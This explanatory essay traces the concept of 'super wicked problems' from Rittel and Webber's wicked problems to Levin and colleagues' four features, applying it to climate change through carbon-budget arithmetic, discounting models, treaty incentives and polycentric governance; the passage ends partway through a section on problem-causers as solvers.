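# Super wicked problems, and why those who cause a problem also try to solve it

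## Where the term "super wicked problem" comes from and what it means

A super wicked problem is a policy problem with four features: time is running out, those who cause the problem also try to solve it, no central authority is strong enough to deal with it, and policy gives too little weight to the future. The environmental policy scholars Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore, Steven Bernstein and Graeme Auld introduced the term in 2007 to describe climate change. They built on the idea of a "wicked problem", which Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber of the University of California, Berkeley, put forward in 1973 as a criticism of their own profession, planning.

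Legal scholars began using the term "super wicked problem" within two years of its introduction, and its inventors have since applied it to COVID-19. The term is also relevant to other hazards whose producers help control them, including nuclear weapons and advanced AI.

### Wicked and tame problems

Planners in the 1960s largely agreed that they should state the goal, list the options, predict what each would cost and achieve, and then pick the best. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that this search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail because of the nature of the problems, and that better data would not help.

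Rittel and Webber's objection starts from the fact that people disagree about goals. A pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so a policy cannot be correct or false in the way that the answer to a sum can. They accepted the idea of an "optimal solution" to a social problem only with severe qualifications. In practice, someone first has to decide whose losses count and how much, and people are usually already fighting about that decision.

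Rittel and Webber first presented the argument in December 1969, to a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Boston, when the public was losing patience with experts of every kind. They began the working-paper version of November 1972 with George Bernard Shaw's line that every profession is a conspiracy against the laity, and added that the public now seemed to have discovered this too.

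The problems that science handles well they called "tame". Tame does not mean easy. An engineer who has to find out whether a bridge will carry a given load may work on it for months, but she knows what the question is, she will know when she has answered it, and a colleague can check the result. Wicked problems offer none of this. Rittel and Webber gave them ten features, which are easiest to see in a single case: a city that wants to do something about traffic congestion. (The features are theirs, the illustrations are not.)

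1. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Congestion may be a shortage of roads, a surplus of cars, or the result of housing that workers can only afford an hour from their jobs.
2. It has no stopping rule. No level of traffic tells the city that the job is done, so work ends when the money or the patience does.
3. Solutions are better or worse, never true or false. A bypass is a good solution for the commuter and a bad one for the family whose bedroom overlooks it.
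4. There is no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution. Traffic may flow freely in the month after a new road opens and clog again ten years later, once people have moved house to take advantage of it.
5. Every solution is a "one-shot operation". The city cannot build an urban motorway as a trial, because the streets it demolished will not come back if the motorway disappoints.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions. Tolls, trams, staggered school hours and working from home are all candidates, and so is whatever somebody thinks of next year.
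7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique. A toll that works in a compact city with a good metro may fail in a sprawling one without.
8. Every wicked problem can be a symptom of another. Congestion may come from house prices, and house prices from restrictions on building.
9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. An official who blames drivers will want tolls, and one who blames the bus service will want buses.
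10. The planner has no right to be wrong. A scientist may publish a hypothesis that later fails and lose nothing by it, whereas a planner is answerable to the people who had to move.

The list works better as a description of a predicament than as a checklist, because its features overlap. The first and ninth are nearly the same, and several others follow from the fact that people want different things from the same street and that building something there changes how they behave.

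Most later readers have still used it as a checklist. Vermaas, in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, points out that writers on public administration adopted the wicked problem but paid hardly any attention to the three dilemmas of planning that the 1973 paper had tied to it. On Vermaas's reading, those dilemmas arise from the institutions planners work in, so no improved method of administration will remove them, and planners would do better to treat public opposition as a chance to learn. This reading bears on the super wicked problem because its inventors offered a new method of policy analysis.

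### Why "wicked" was not enough

Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, read the 1973 paper as advice to identify the kind of problem before deciding how to analyse it. They counted cost-benefit analysis among the methods that Rittel and Webber had challenged, along with "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for searching until one finds an option that is good enough. They agreed with this criticism, but objected that "wicked" arguably describes most policy problems. Schools, pensions, policing and health care all lack a stopping rule and a conclusive test. An analyst who hears that climate change is wicked therefore learns little more than that it is a matter of public policy, and nothing about why it should need different treatment from health insurance reform.

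The congested city has one of the four added features, since the driver who complains about the traffic is part of it, but a super wicked problem has all four at once. If the council votes down a toll this year, its supporters can try again in five years, and the delay means five more years of queues. The city also has a government with the power to impose the toll. Levin and colleagues call the four features "unique" to super wicked problems, which seems too strong if it means each feature separately. The combination sets the class apart, though critics have disputed whether it identifies a real class.

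### From three features to four

The term first appeared in *Playing It Forward*, a paper that Levin, Cashore, Bernstein and Auld presented at the International Studies Association convention in Chicago, held from 28 February to 3 March 2007. In the subtitle, they described climate change as a "super wicked" problem and recommended addressing it through "progressive incrementalism", meaning small policy steps that accumulate in one direction. They revised the paper in 2009.

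Richard Lazarus, an American professor of environmental law, brought the term into legal scholarship that same year in a *Cornell Law Review* article that credited the four authors. The *Environmental Law Reporter* carried the article a year later as *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change* (Lazarus, 2010). Lazarus expected President Obama and the new Congress to attempt sweeping climate legislation, which would have been the first major federal environmental statute since the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. He was concerned with how such a law could survive later politicians.

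Lazarus quoted the 2007 paper as naming three features beyond those of an ordinary wicked problem: time is running out, there is no central authority, and those who seek to solve the problem also cause it. In their 2012 article in *Policy Sciences*, the journal that had published Rittel and Webber, the four authors listed four features, adding the irrational discounting of the future.

It is less clear when they added the fourth feature. Curry (2012), in *Messes and super wicked problems*, a post on a climate blog, copied out Wikipedia's entry on wicked problems as it stood that March, two months before the *Policy Sciences* article came out. The entry already listed four features and mentioned the revised paper, which the authors had presented at a climate congress in Copenhagen in March 2009. The fourth feature was therefore in circulation before the article came out, and was plausibly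 added in the Copenhagen revision. The authors do not distinguish between the versions. In the abstract of their later article on the pandemic, included in Carleton University's *Graeme Auld has article on COVID-19 and the climate crisis*, they write that they "originally formulated" all four features for the climate crisis, and they cite the papers of 2007, 2009 and 2012 together. That is hard to reconcile with Lazarus's quotation, unless he took a short list from a paper that discussed discounting elsewhere.

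The date matters less than whether the fourth feature, irrational discounting, should be listed separately, because Levin and colleagues describe it as partly a result of the other three. Someone who doubts that it should be listed separately could still accept everything else they wrote.

Its name also changed. Wikipedia's entry called it "hyperbolic discounting", an economist's term for discounting the near future steeply and the distant future gently, so that waiting from today until tomorrow feels much worse than waiting one extra day a year from now. By 2012 the authors preferred to say that policies discount the future "irrationally". The newer phrase is vaguer but suits their argument better, since they mainly criticize the policies governments adopt, and only secondarily the psychology of individuals.

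### The four features

Climate change is the authors' model case throughout, and they state the features with it in mind:

1. Time is running out. The damage grows with each year of delay and at some point becomes too great to stop or reverse, so people who lose a vote on climate policy cannot count on a second attempt.
2. Those who cause the problem also seek to solve it. Everyone who campaigns for lower emissions produces some, by heating a home or travelling to work. (The published wordings of this feature differ, and the difference matters once the causers are companies instead of households.)
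3. The central authority needed to address the problem is weak or does not exist. No government controls all the choices that determine emissions, which are spread over states, economic sectors and several levels of administration.
4. Policy discounts the future irrationally. Voters and officials who have overwhelming evidence of a catastrophic risk go on making decisions with very short horizons.

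Wikipedia's editors gave an explanation of this list that Curry also reproduced. They wrote that the features of a wicked problem describe the problem, while those of a super wicked problem describe whoever is trying to solve it. This is a helpful way to remember the difference, and it is true of three of the four super wicked features. The exception is the deadline, which comes from the chemistry of the atmosphere and would exist whoever was in charge.

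The category has widened over time. In 2012 Levin and colleagues wrote of "a new class of global environmental problems", with climate change as the prototype. A pandemic is not an environmental problem in the ordinary sense, so when they assessed COVID-19 as super wicked, they were in effect treating the four features as a definition that other kinds of hazard might meet. The wording of the features allows this, although the second reads differently when the harm is not caused by the daily life of nearly everybody.

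### A different tragedy from Hardin's

Levin and colleagues call the result of the four features a "tragedy": people recognise together that they must act now, but the immediate burden of changing their behaviour overwhelms the political system's ability to respond. When they wrote, decision-makers broadly agreed that warming should stay below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels, and countries had recognised in the Cancún Agreements of December 2010 that the evidence might require a limit of 1.5 °C. Yet twenty years of international and domestic effort had not stopped emissions from accelerating, and the negotiations that followed the Kyoto Protocol had produced no legally binding commitments to cuts on the scale required. At a conference in Durban in 2011, countries had agreed on a roadmap towards a legal framework, but they might not ratify that framework until 2020, by which time, according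 to the scientists, emissions should already have peaked.

The word "tragedy" invites comparison with the "tragedy of the commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. In his example, herders share an open pasture. A herder who adds one animal keeps the whole gain, *g*, while all *n* herders share the damage, *d*. If they share it equally, the herder benefits from adding the animal whenever *g* is greater than *d*/*n*. With a hundred herders, that is true even when the damage is fifty times the gain. Because every herder has the same incentive, together they ruin the pasture, without anyone making a mistake or changing their mind. The remedy is to change the rules of access. Levin and colleagues note that both Hardin and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, concentrated on arrangements that control or exclude access.

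In a super wicked problem, people's short-term interests conflict with their own long-term ones. Levin and colleagues write of "battles we are waging against ourselves". Hardin's tragedy, by contrast, disappears if a single herder has the whole pasture, because all the damage then falls on the person who causes it. But a lone herder can still overgraze the land if every spring he resolves to sell some animals in the autumn and every autumn he finds a reason to wait another year. He needs a way to hold himself to the plan he made in spring. A government has the same problem when it sets a target for a date well in the future and finds the costs just as unwelcome when the date approaches, so Levin and colleagues looked for policies that would be hard to undo.

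This is also why they are impatient with conventional policy analysis, which they say treats preferences as fixed and concentrates on short-term self-interest. If a society prefers action when it plans but delay when the plan requires sacrifices, an analyst who treats either preference as fixed will misunderstand the problem.

Climate change involves both tragedies, so the contrast with Hardin is limited here. A country that cuts its emissions bears the cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so it faces the same incentives as Hardin's herder. Levin and colleagues acknowledge this under their third feature, where they write that the lack of control over all the relevant choices adds to the general difficulty of cooperation among states with no ruler above them. They are best read as claiming that climate change contains a commons problem and would still be hard to solve without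 it.

Cashore has since sorted problems into four types, according to a summary by the IPPA, an international association of policy scholars: commons, optimization, compromise and prioritization. Climate change belongs to the last type. In his view, most analysts working for governments, businesses and the United Nations have spent thirty years treating prioritization problems as one of the other three types, and so have chosen tools that serve human material interests, even though those interests cause the problems. This is a bolder position than the one in the 2012 article, because it treats the commons diagnosis as mistaken rather than only incomplete.

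Levin and colleagues use the word "irrational" in an unusual way. An economist would normally ask whether a person's choices over time are consistent with some reasonable discount rate. Levin and colleagues start instead from collective rationality, meaning that a society acts rationally if it deals with climate change as scientists have described it. Hardly any government, acting alone or with others, had policies that matched the scientific evidence, and they call this mismatch irrational. The standard is clear enough for emissions, and it is much firmer than anything Rittel and Webber thought a planner could have, since they held that nobody can say definitively what the problem is when it is a wicked one.

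## Time pressure, short-sighted policy and the lack of a central authority

Three of the four features concern how long people have to solve the problem, how they weigh the future, and whether anyone can give orders to everyone involved. Climate change has all three, and simple arithmetic shows how each one works.

### Why a physical problem does not wait

Lazarus compared the atmosphere to a bathtub to explain why time is short. The water level rises as long as more comes in from the tap than goes out through the drain. The water in the tub is a stock, an amount at a given moment, and the water passing through the tap or the drain is a flow, an amount per minute. The carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere is the stock, human emissions are the tap, and the plants, soils and oceans that absorb carbon dioxide are the drain. The drain removes only about half of what people add each year, so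 a small cut in emissions slows the rise without stopping it.

Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere as long as emissions exceed removal, but people find this hard to keep in mind. John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney, who study how people reason about complex systems, asked graduate students at MIT to sketch the emissions that would hold atmospheric carbon dioxide steady. Most drew emissions well above the rate of removal, as though carbon dioxide would stop building up once emissions stopped rising. Anyone who believes that will think it safe to wait until the damage is obvious before acting.

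The figures for 2026 could be misread in the same way. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the annual accounts of an international team of scientists. Much of the fall comes from oil, which the conflict with Iran has made scarce and expensive. But peat fires and damaged forests in south-east Asia have pushed total emissions up to a projected 43.3 billion tonnes, from 42.8 billion the year before. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) calculates that the total would have dipped to about 42.6 billion tonnes without the increase from land. Even then, carbon dioxide would have kept building up in the atmosphere, because emissions would still have been far more than the land and oceans can absorb.

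No one controls how much carbon natural sinks remove from the air, either. The land absorbed much less carbon during the El Niño of 2023–24, then more in 2025 than in any other year on record. Carbon Brief reports that scientists expect the present El Niño to weaken the land sink again in 2027.

Levin and colleagues compared the politics of climate change with those of American health care. The campaign for universal coverage failed in 1993, but its supporters regrouped, built a larger coalition, and got a different result under President Obama. In most political disputes, the losing side tries again, and the two sides often compromise. A climate coalition can also try again, but the problem will be harder by then, and no compromise can change how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes.

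Delaying health care reform also did harm, because people went without treatment during the seventeen years between the two attempts. But it did not make insuring everybody physically harder, whereas delay on climate change uses up the means of solving the problem.

### What a year of delay costs

Warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. A limit on warming therefore implies a limit on total emissions, and the remaining carbon budget is the amount people can still emit before reaching it. We can use this budget to calculate the consequences of delay.

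Let *E* be today's emissions per year and *B* the remaining budget, and suppose that emissions fall in a straight line to zero over *T* years. On a graph, the emissions still to come form a triangle with height *E* and base *T*. Its area, *ET*/2, must not exceed *B*, so the longest permissible decline is

*T* = 2*B*/*E*.

If the remaining budget is 200 billion tonnes and emissions are 40 billion a year, a steady decline to zero can take at most ten years, with emissions falling by 4 billion tonnes each year. If emissions stay at 40 billion for another year before the decline starts, 160 billion tonnes remain, so the decline can take at most eight years and the annual cut rises to 5 billion.

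Waiting one year therefore shortens the transition by two years. This holds whatever the figures, because 2(*B* − *E*)/*E* is always *T* − 2. A year at full emissions uses as much of the budget as two average years of the decline. The transition starts a year later and has to finish a year earlier.

The Global Carbon Project now estimates the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes. At the present rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year, that would last about three and a half years. If emissions began to fall in a straight line at once, they would have to reach zero in 6.9 years, a cut of 6.2 billion tonnes each year. If the decline began a year later, it would have to take 4.9 years, and the annual cut would rise to 8.8 billion tonnes. Fossil emissions fell by roughly 2 billion tonnes in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy, and most of that fall was reversed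 a year later.

These numbers depend heavily on the temperature limit and the accepted risk of exceeding it. A second scientific team, which publishes the annual Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC), estimated a budget of 130 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C from the start of 2026. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), that budget gives an even chance of staying below the limit; the budget for an 83 per cent chance is only 30 billion tonnes. Budgets for higher limits are much larger. A year ago, the Global Carbon Project put them at 525 billion tonnes for 1.7 °C and 1,055 billion for 2 °C, counted from January 2026. The table applies the formula to each budget, using emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes a year in every case.

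| Limit | Budget (billion tonnes) | Years to zero, starting at once | Years to zero, after a year's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C, latest estimate | 150 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 °C, even chance | 130 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 °C, 83 per cent chance | 30 | 1.4 | budget exceeded |
| 1.7 °C | 525 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| 2 °C | 1,055 | 48.7 | 46.7 |

Two years matter far more to a plan that has seven years than to one that has forty-nine. Atmospheric chemistry determines how much warming follows from a given total of emissions, but people choose the temperature limit and the odds of staying within it, and most of the urgency depends on those choices. Estimates of the remaining budget also change. The budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C did not shrink during 2025, although the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes, because scientists found that human-caused warming had increased less than they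 expected, which largely offset those emissions. Climate Change Tracker still expects that budget to run out in 2029.

Many official plans now assume that the world will pass 1.5 °C of warming and later return to it. According to the UN's latest Emissions Gap Report, as summarised in the German dpa-AFX news report *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), returning to 1.5 °C by the end of the century would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035, measured from 2025. Countries' current plans, if fully carried out, would achieve at most 8 and 15 per cent. The return also requires someone to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. The Global Carbon Project finds that new removal methods, as opposed to planting trees, currently offset less than thirty minutes of the world's annual fossil emissions.

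In 2012, Levin and colleagues cited a 2006 estimate that the world had about ten years to bring emissions to a peak. That date passed a decade ago, and total emissions are at a record high. Further effort still matters because each additional tonne adds to the warming, so running out of time is better understood as losing options in order, the strictest first. A strict limit that the world had decades to meet in 1990 is now almost out of reach, and looser limits are also slipping out of reach, but more slowly.

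### Planned every year and never carried out

A government that understood all this might still put off acting. Economists have a simple model of how that happens, usually called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. A person values a stream of costs and benefits as

*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + *δ*³*u*₃ + …),

where *u*₀ is what happens now and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are what happens in later years. The factor *δ* is ordinary discounting, and it shrinks each further year by the same proportion. The factor *β* is the unusual part. It shrinks everything that is not happening now, by the same amount whether it comes next year or in thirty years.

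If *β* = 0.5 and *δ* = 1, a person counts the whole future at half weight and otherwise does not mind waiting. For example, an action might bring a loss of 6 now and a gain of 10 a year later. Acting today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so the person declines. Acting next year is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = +2, because the loss and the gain are both in the future and count half, so the person plans to do it then. But when next year arrives, the loss is immediate again, the value of acting is back to −1, and the person postpones it for another year. The person therefore never acts, even though a year in advance they always judge the action well worth doing.

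Preferences of this kind are time-inconsistent, because a person who has them plans to act later but prefers to delay again when the date arrives. Heavy discounting alone does not produce them. Someone with *β* = 1 and *δ* = 0.5 also counts next year at half weight and also values acting today at −1. Postponing the action by a year multiplies both its cost and its benefit by *δ*, so the planned action is worth −0.5, and this person never acts or plans to. An ordinary discounter may care very little about the future, but does not change his mind just because the date has arrived.

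Levin and colleagues gave the example of a reformed smoker who resolves on Monday not to smoke on Thursday, and pays someone to hide her cigarettes because she does not trust herself to keep the resolution. They argued that governments make similar resolutions without any such safeguard. Governments announce commitments that have little or no immediate effect, partly because they expect the costs to fall by the time the commitments apply, but when the date comes, the short-term costs are as prominent as ever.

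A government that expects costs to fall may be right. Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper, and a country that put off buying them in 2005 saved money on each one. But prices fell largely because other people bought early, so not everyone can wait. Falling costs can also get a government to act even if it remains just as short-sighted. In the model's example, if the cost falls from 6 to below 5, acting today is worthwhile even to a person who counts the future at half weight.

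### Can an economist object to "irrational"?

Levin and colleagues call policy "irrational" when it falls short of what the science requires, whether or not it fits the quasi-hyperbolic model. They add in a footnote that debates about the "rational" discount rate may contribute to the irrational response.

To an economist, this looks like assuming the answer. Science can tell a government what will happen if it emits a certain amount, but not how much the present generation ought to give up in order to prevent it. That depends on how one weighs people against each other across time, and economists who are entirely consistent disagree about it. Many of them use a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, in which the discount rate is

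*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*.

Here *ρ* is the weight taken off a person's welfare only because they live later, *g* is economic growth, and *η* measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern chose values that gave a discount rate of about 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, preferred about 5.5 per cent, close to the return that investors earn on capital. Preventing £100 of damage a century from now is worth about £25 today at Stern's rate and less than 50 pence at Nordhaus's. Stern recommended large emissions cuts at once and Nordhaus a gradual start, but neither had preferences like the smoker's.

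A discount rate that falls over longer periods need not be a weakness, because it can result from uncertainty about the right rate, as the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 7 per cent, averaging the two present values gives an effective rate of nearly 4 per cent for a benefit a year away, but only 1.7 per cent for one a century away. At 7 per cent, the benefit a century away is worth almost nothing today, so the average comes almost entirely from the 1 per cent case.

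The paper supports a good reply, although it does not put it in quite this way. Governments chose the temperature limits themselves, in Cancún and later in Paris. If a government adopts a goal and then adopts policies that cannot reach it, no discount rate explains the mismatch, since a government that really preferred the warmer world would have no reason to adopt the goal. The charge of irrationality then becomes the weaker but more defensible claim that policy falls short of what governments say they want. An economist can answer that signing a declaration takes little effort and that what governments spend reveals what they want. That may well be right about some governments, but those governments would then be insincere, and a remedy designed for weak will would not work on them.

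The smoker is also one person, while a country is many people. When one government adopts a climate policy and the next repeals it, the reason may be that different people won the election, not that anyone changed their mind, though from the outside it looks much like a broken resolution. Levin and colleagues describe the struggle over climate policy as one that people wage against themselves. That description fits a government that misses its own target better than a country whose two main parties want opposite things. The United States, which has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, looks more like the second case.

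### Ten countries and no government

Even if every country were patient, they would still have to act together, and no world government exists to make them. In a simple example with ten equal countries, cutting emissions costs a country 4 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. A country that cuts alone pays 4 and gets 1 back, so it loses 3. If all ten cut, each pays 4 and receives 10, so it gains 6. Every country wants that outcome, but each would do better still by letting the other nine cut, because it would then receive 9 and pay nothing.

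A partial agreement helps somewhat. If five countries cut, each receives 5 at a cost of 4 and gains 1, while the five that stay out gain 5 each. The members are better off than with no agreement but much worse off than the countries that stay out, which is an uncomfortable position for a government before an election. An authority that could fine every country more than 3 for failing to cut would solve the problem, and almost no country would ever have to pay the fine, because cutting would be cheaper.

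Within each country, provinces, cities and separate ministries for energy, farming or transport make many of the choices, so the situation is more complicated than a game between states. Levin and colleagues observed that even a strong global agreement would have to work through all of these levels at once.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol is the closest climate diplomacy has come to such a fine. It gave rich countries binding targets, and any that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2011 they were far above it. That December, the day after the Durban conference ended, the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars, largely on credits from other countries. The protocol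 allowed any member to leave on a year's notice, and Canada was out by December 2012. The penalty applied only to members, so Canada avoided it by leaving. In the terms of the ten-country example, Canada saved its 4 and lost the 1 that its own cuts would have brought it.

The diplomats who wrote the Paris Agreement of 2015 had this experience in mind. They dropped binding targets and let each country set its own, called a nationally determined contribution. Each country must submit a new target every five years that goes further than the last, and report on its progress, but it is not obliged to achieve the target. Every five years the members also review their combined progress towards holding warming well below 2 °C and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. A committee looks into failures to comply, but it must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Almost every country joined, and fewer would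 probably have done so if the agreement had included fines.

The United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice. It first joined in 2016, and President Trump announced in June 2017 that he intended to leave. Members cannot give notice in their first three years and must then wait another year, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). The country had rejoined by February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. The country is also due to leave the parent treaty, the 1992 UN climate convention, in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). That exit may be harder to undo. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so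 a future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether that would require a new Senate vote.

For the second year running, the United States sent no delegation to the annual UN climate conference, held this November in Antalya, Turkey. In *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, Nevitt (2026) expected people to judge the meeting less by its results than by who took the American place. Democratic politicians came anyway and promised that the country would return "with humility". Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona recalled telling partners after Trump's first term that it was an aberration, and then he won again. How much a promise to rejoin is worth now depends on the next election.

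No other country has left the agreement since the American withdrawal, as André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the previous conference, pointed out. This is evidence against the fear that one large defection would make the agreement collapse. It would be stronger evidence if membership required more, but a country can stay in and do less, and several seem to be doing so. The EU has relaxed its plan to phase out petrol cars, New Zealand has cut its target for methane, and Canada has abandoned a planned cap on emissions from oil and gas, according to a New York Times report relayed in Sada El-Balad's *غياب أمريكي للعام الثاني عن قمة المناخ*. Britain and Japan are pressing ahead, according to the same report.

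Courts have tried to supply some of the missing authority. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave an advisory opinion that the General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges held unanimously that countries' plans under the Paris Agreement must represent their highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the 1.5 °C goal. They also found that customary international law requires all countries, including those outside the climate treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate. A country that breaches these duties commits a wrongful act, and may have to stop and pay reparation if a claimant can show that the breach caused the harm. The judges said that producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration for them and subsidising them could be wrongful acts of this kind.

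In principle, this prevents countries from withdrawing as Canada did, because a country cannot leave customary law by giving notice. Enforcement is difficult, however, because an advisory opinion is not binding and a country can bring a case at the court only against a country that has accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, during a dispute with Nicaragua. The opinion will probably matter most in national courts, where judges can cite it in rulings that governments have to obey.

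### Ostrom's case for many centres of authority

In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, Elinor Ostrom argued that a global treaty on emissions was unlikely to come soon or to be enough when it did, and that nobody needed to wait for it. She recommended polycentric governance, in which many formally independent decision-making bodies make rules at different scales and take account of what the others do. A city, a province, a country and a group of countries can all limit the same emissions, each using powers that the others lack.

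Her confidence in this dated from the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge the many small police forces of American cities into a few large ones. She and her colleagues compared forces that served similar neighbourhoods and found no case in which the large central department did better than the smaller ones across their measures of service. The small forces patrolled and answered calls, and shared the services that benefit from size, such as crime laboratories. She concluded that the right scale differs from task to task.

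Applied to climate change, Ostrom's argument implies that a country that cuts emissions gets local benefits as well as its small share of the global benefit, which is all the ten-country example counts. A city that replaces diesel buses also gets cleaner air, and a household that insulates its roof gets a lower bill. If these local benefits were worth more than 3, the country in the example would be better off cutting emissions even if no other country did. Ostrom also argued that people are more willing to cooperate when they trust others to do the same, and that this trust grows more easily among people who can see and monitor one another. And when many governments try different policies at once, they can copy the ones that work.

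She also warned that factories may move to places with weaker rules, which economists call leakage. Governments may adopt contradictory policies, companies may sell credits for reductions that never happened, and some places will benefit from other people's efforts without contributing. Because of these dangers, she still supported global agreements, though she proposed to stop treating them as the first step.

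The record since then supports her in part. China accounts for half of the emissions that the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles, according to the Global Carbon Project, although no treaty sets it an enforceable target. Its more likely reasons are industrial advantage, cleaner air and less imported oil. In Antalya, a coalition of mostly Democratic American governors, mayors and members of Congress brought about 120 delegates, more than many countries did. Reuters quoted the environment minister of the Marshall Islands as saying that state and local decisions can make "a major difference". Total emissions have grown by only 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent in the decade before. This is a large achievement for a system with no central authority, but clean technology still offsets only about two-thirds of the emissions that growing demand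 for energy would otherwise add, and total emissions have not yet begun a lasting decline.

If cities and provinces can do much of the work, as Ostrom argues, the lack of a central global authority is a handicap but does not explain failure. Levin and colleagues partly accept this. In 2012 they noted that carbon markets were appearing wherever someone had enough authority to create one, and they saw a possible way forward in policies that begin with a small group and spread.

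### How the three features make one another worse

Levin and colleagues describe irrational discounting as partly a result of the other features. Together, the examples above show that the features affect one another in several directions.

Suppose the person who counts the future at half weight faces a cost of acting that rises by 1 with each year of delay, as it does when a carbon budget is shrinking. In the first year the action costs 6, and the person prefers to plan it for the second year, when it will cost 7 and still bring a benefit of 10. In the second year the person plans it for the third, at a cost of 8, and in the third for the fourth, at 9. By the fourth year, waiting again would raise the cost to 10, which cancels the benefit, so after three sincere plans to act the person reasonably gives up. Without the time pressure, the delay would have lost the person some years of benefit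 rather than the whole opportunity.

Discounting also undermines treaties. Suppose that in the ten-country example the benefits arrive a year after the costs, and that every government gives the future half the weight of the present. Seven countries negotiate an agreement to cut emissions next year. When they sign, both the costs and the benefits are in the future, so the agreement is worth 0.5 × (7 − 4) = +1.5 to each country. A year later, the costs are immediate but the benefits are still in the future, so keeping the agreement is worth 0.5 × 7 − 4 = −0.5. All seven now want to be released, although they signed in good faith. Under these assumptions, a treaty needs at least five members to be worth signing and nine to be worth keeping. An authority that could enforce the original agreement would benefit each of them.

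The lack of a central authority shortens the time horizon of even patient governments. A patient government will make sacrifices now for a benefit in 2060 if it expects other countries to keep their commitments until then. Canada has left one agreement and the United States has left another twice, so the government has good reason to expect less of others and will give the distant benefit less weight. Outside observers will find it hard to distinguish this caution from short-sightedness.

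Time pressure also weakens the best answer to the lack of a central authority, Ostrom's centres of decision. They need years to build trust by watching each other keep promises, and to learn which policies work by waiting for results. At the present rate, the world will emit about 173 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide during one American presidential term, which is more than the whole remaining budget for 1.5 °C. For 2 °C, there are still decades for trial and error to work, provided that the people who run the trials want them to succeed.

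## What it means that those who cause a problem also try to solve it

The wording of the second feature varies. Levin and colleagues write in their introduction that those who cause the problem "also seek to provide a solution", and a few pages later they write that those who want to end the problem are causing it. In *The coronavirus pandemic as an analogy for future sustainability challenges*, the people who "created the problem" are also trying to solve it. All of these wordings fit a commuter who votes for a carbon tax, a rich country with large coal mines, and a chemical company that writes its own safety code. But the three are likely to fail for different reasons. The commuter may not keep to the resolution, the country has little reason to act, and the company may act promptly but choose a remedy that suits its business better than it suits its neighbours.

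### Everyone contributes, including the campaigners

Levin and colleagues meant that ordinary people, such as commuters, help cause climate change. Even a campaigner who buys an efficient car and switches to clean electricity still causes some emissions. By the figures they cite, homes produce roughly 17 per cent of American carbon dioxide emissions and passenger vehicles 20 per cent. They contrast climate change with environmental problems that have "discrete antagonists and protagonists", as when a factory discharges waste into a river and the town downstream suffers.

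*Managing pandemics as super wicked problems* (Auld, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021), by the same four authors, found this pattern in COVID-19 too. The virus spread through travel, trade and social contact, all of which people value, so those who wanted the pandemic to end also helped spread the virus.

If this is what the second feature means, the main obstacle is a lack of self-restraint. Winning a vote settles less than usual, because the winners still have to change how they live and may regret their decision once they feel its effects. The natural response is precommitment, which means making a decision now that makes it harder to change course later.

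Auld and colleagues support this reading by observing that almost nobody wants climate change, whereas gun control and abortion have clear supporters and opponents. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because people who all dislike a harm can still have opposite interests in the activity that causes it. Tobacco companies don't want lung cancer, but they do want to sell cigarettes. In the case of climate change, a coal company loses far more from the end of coal than a commuter does.

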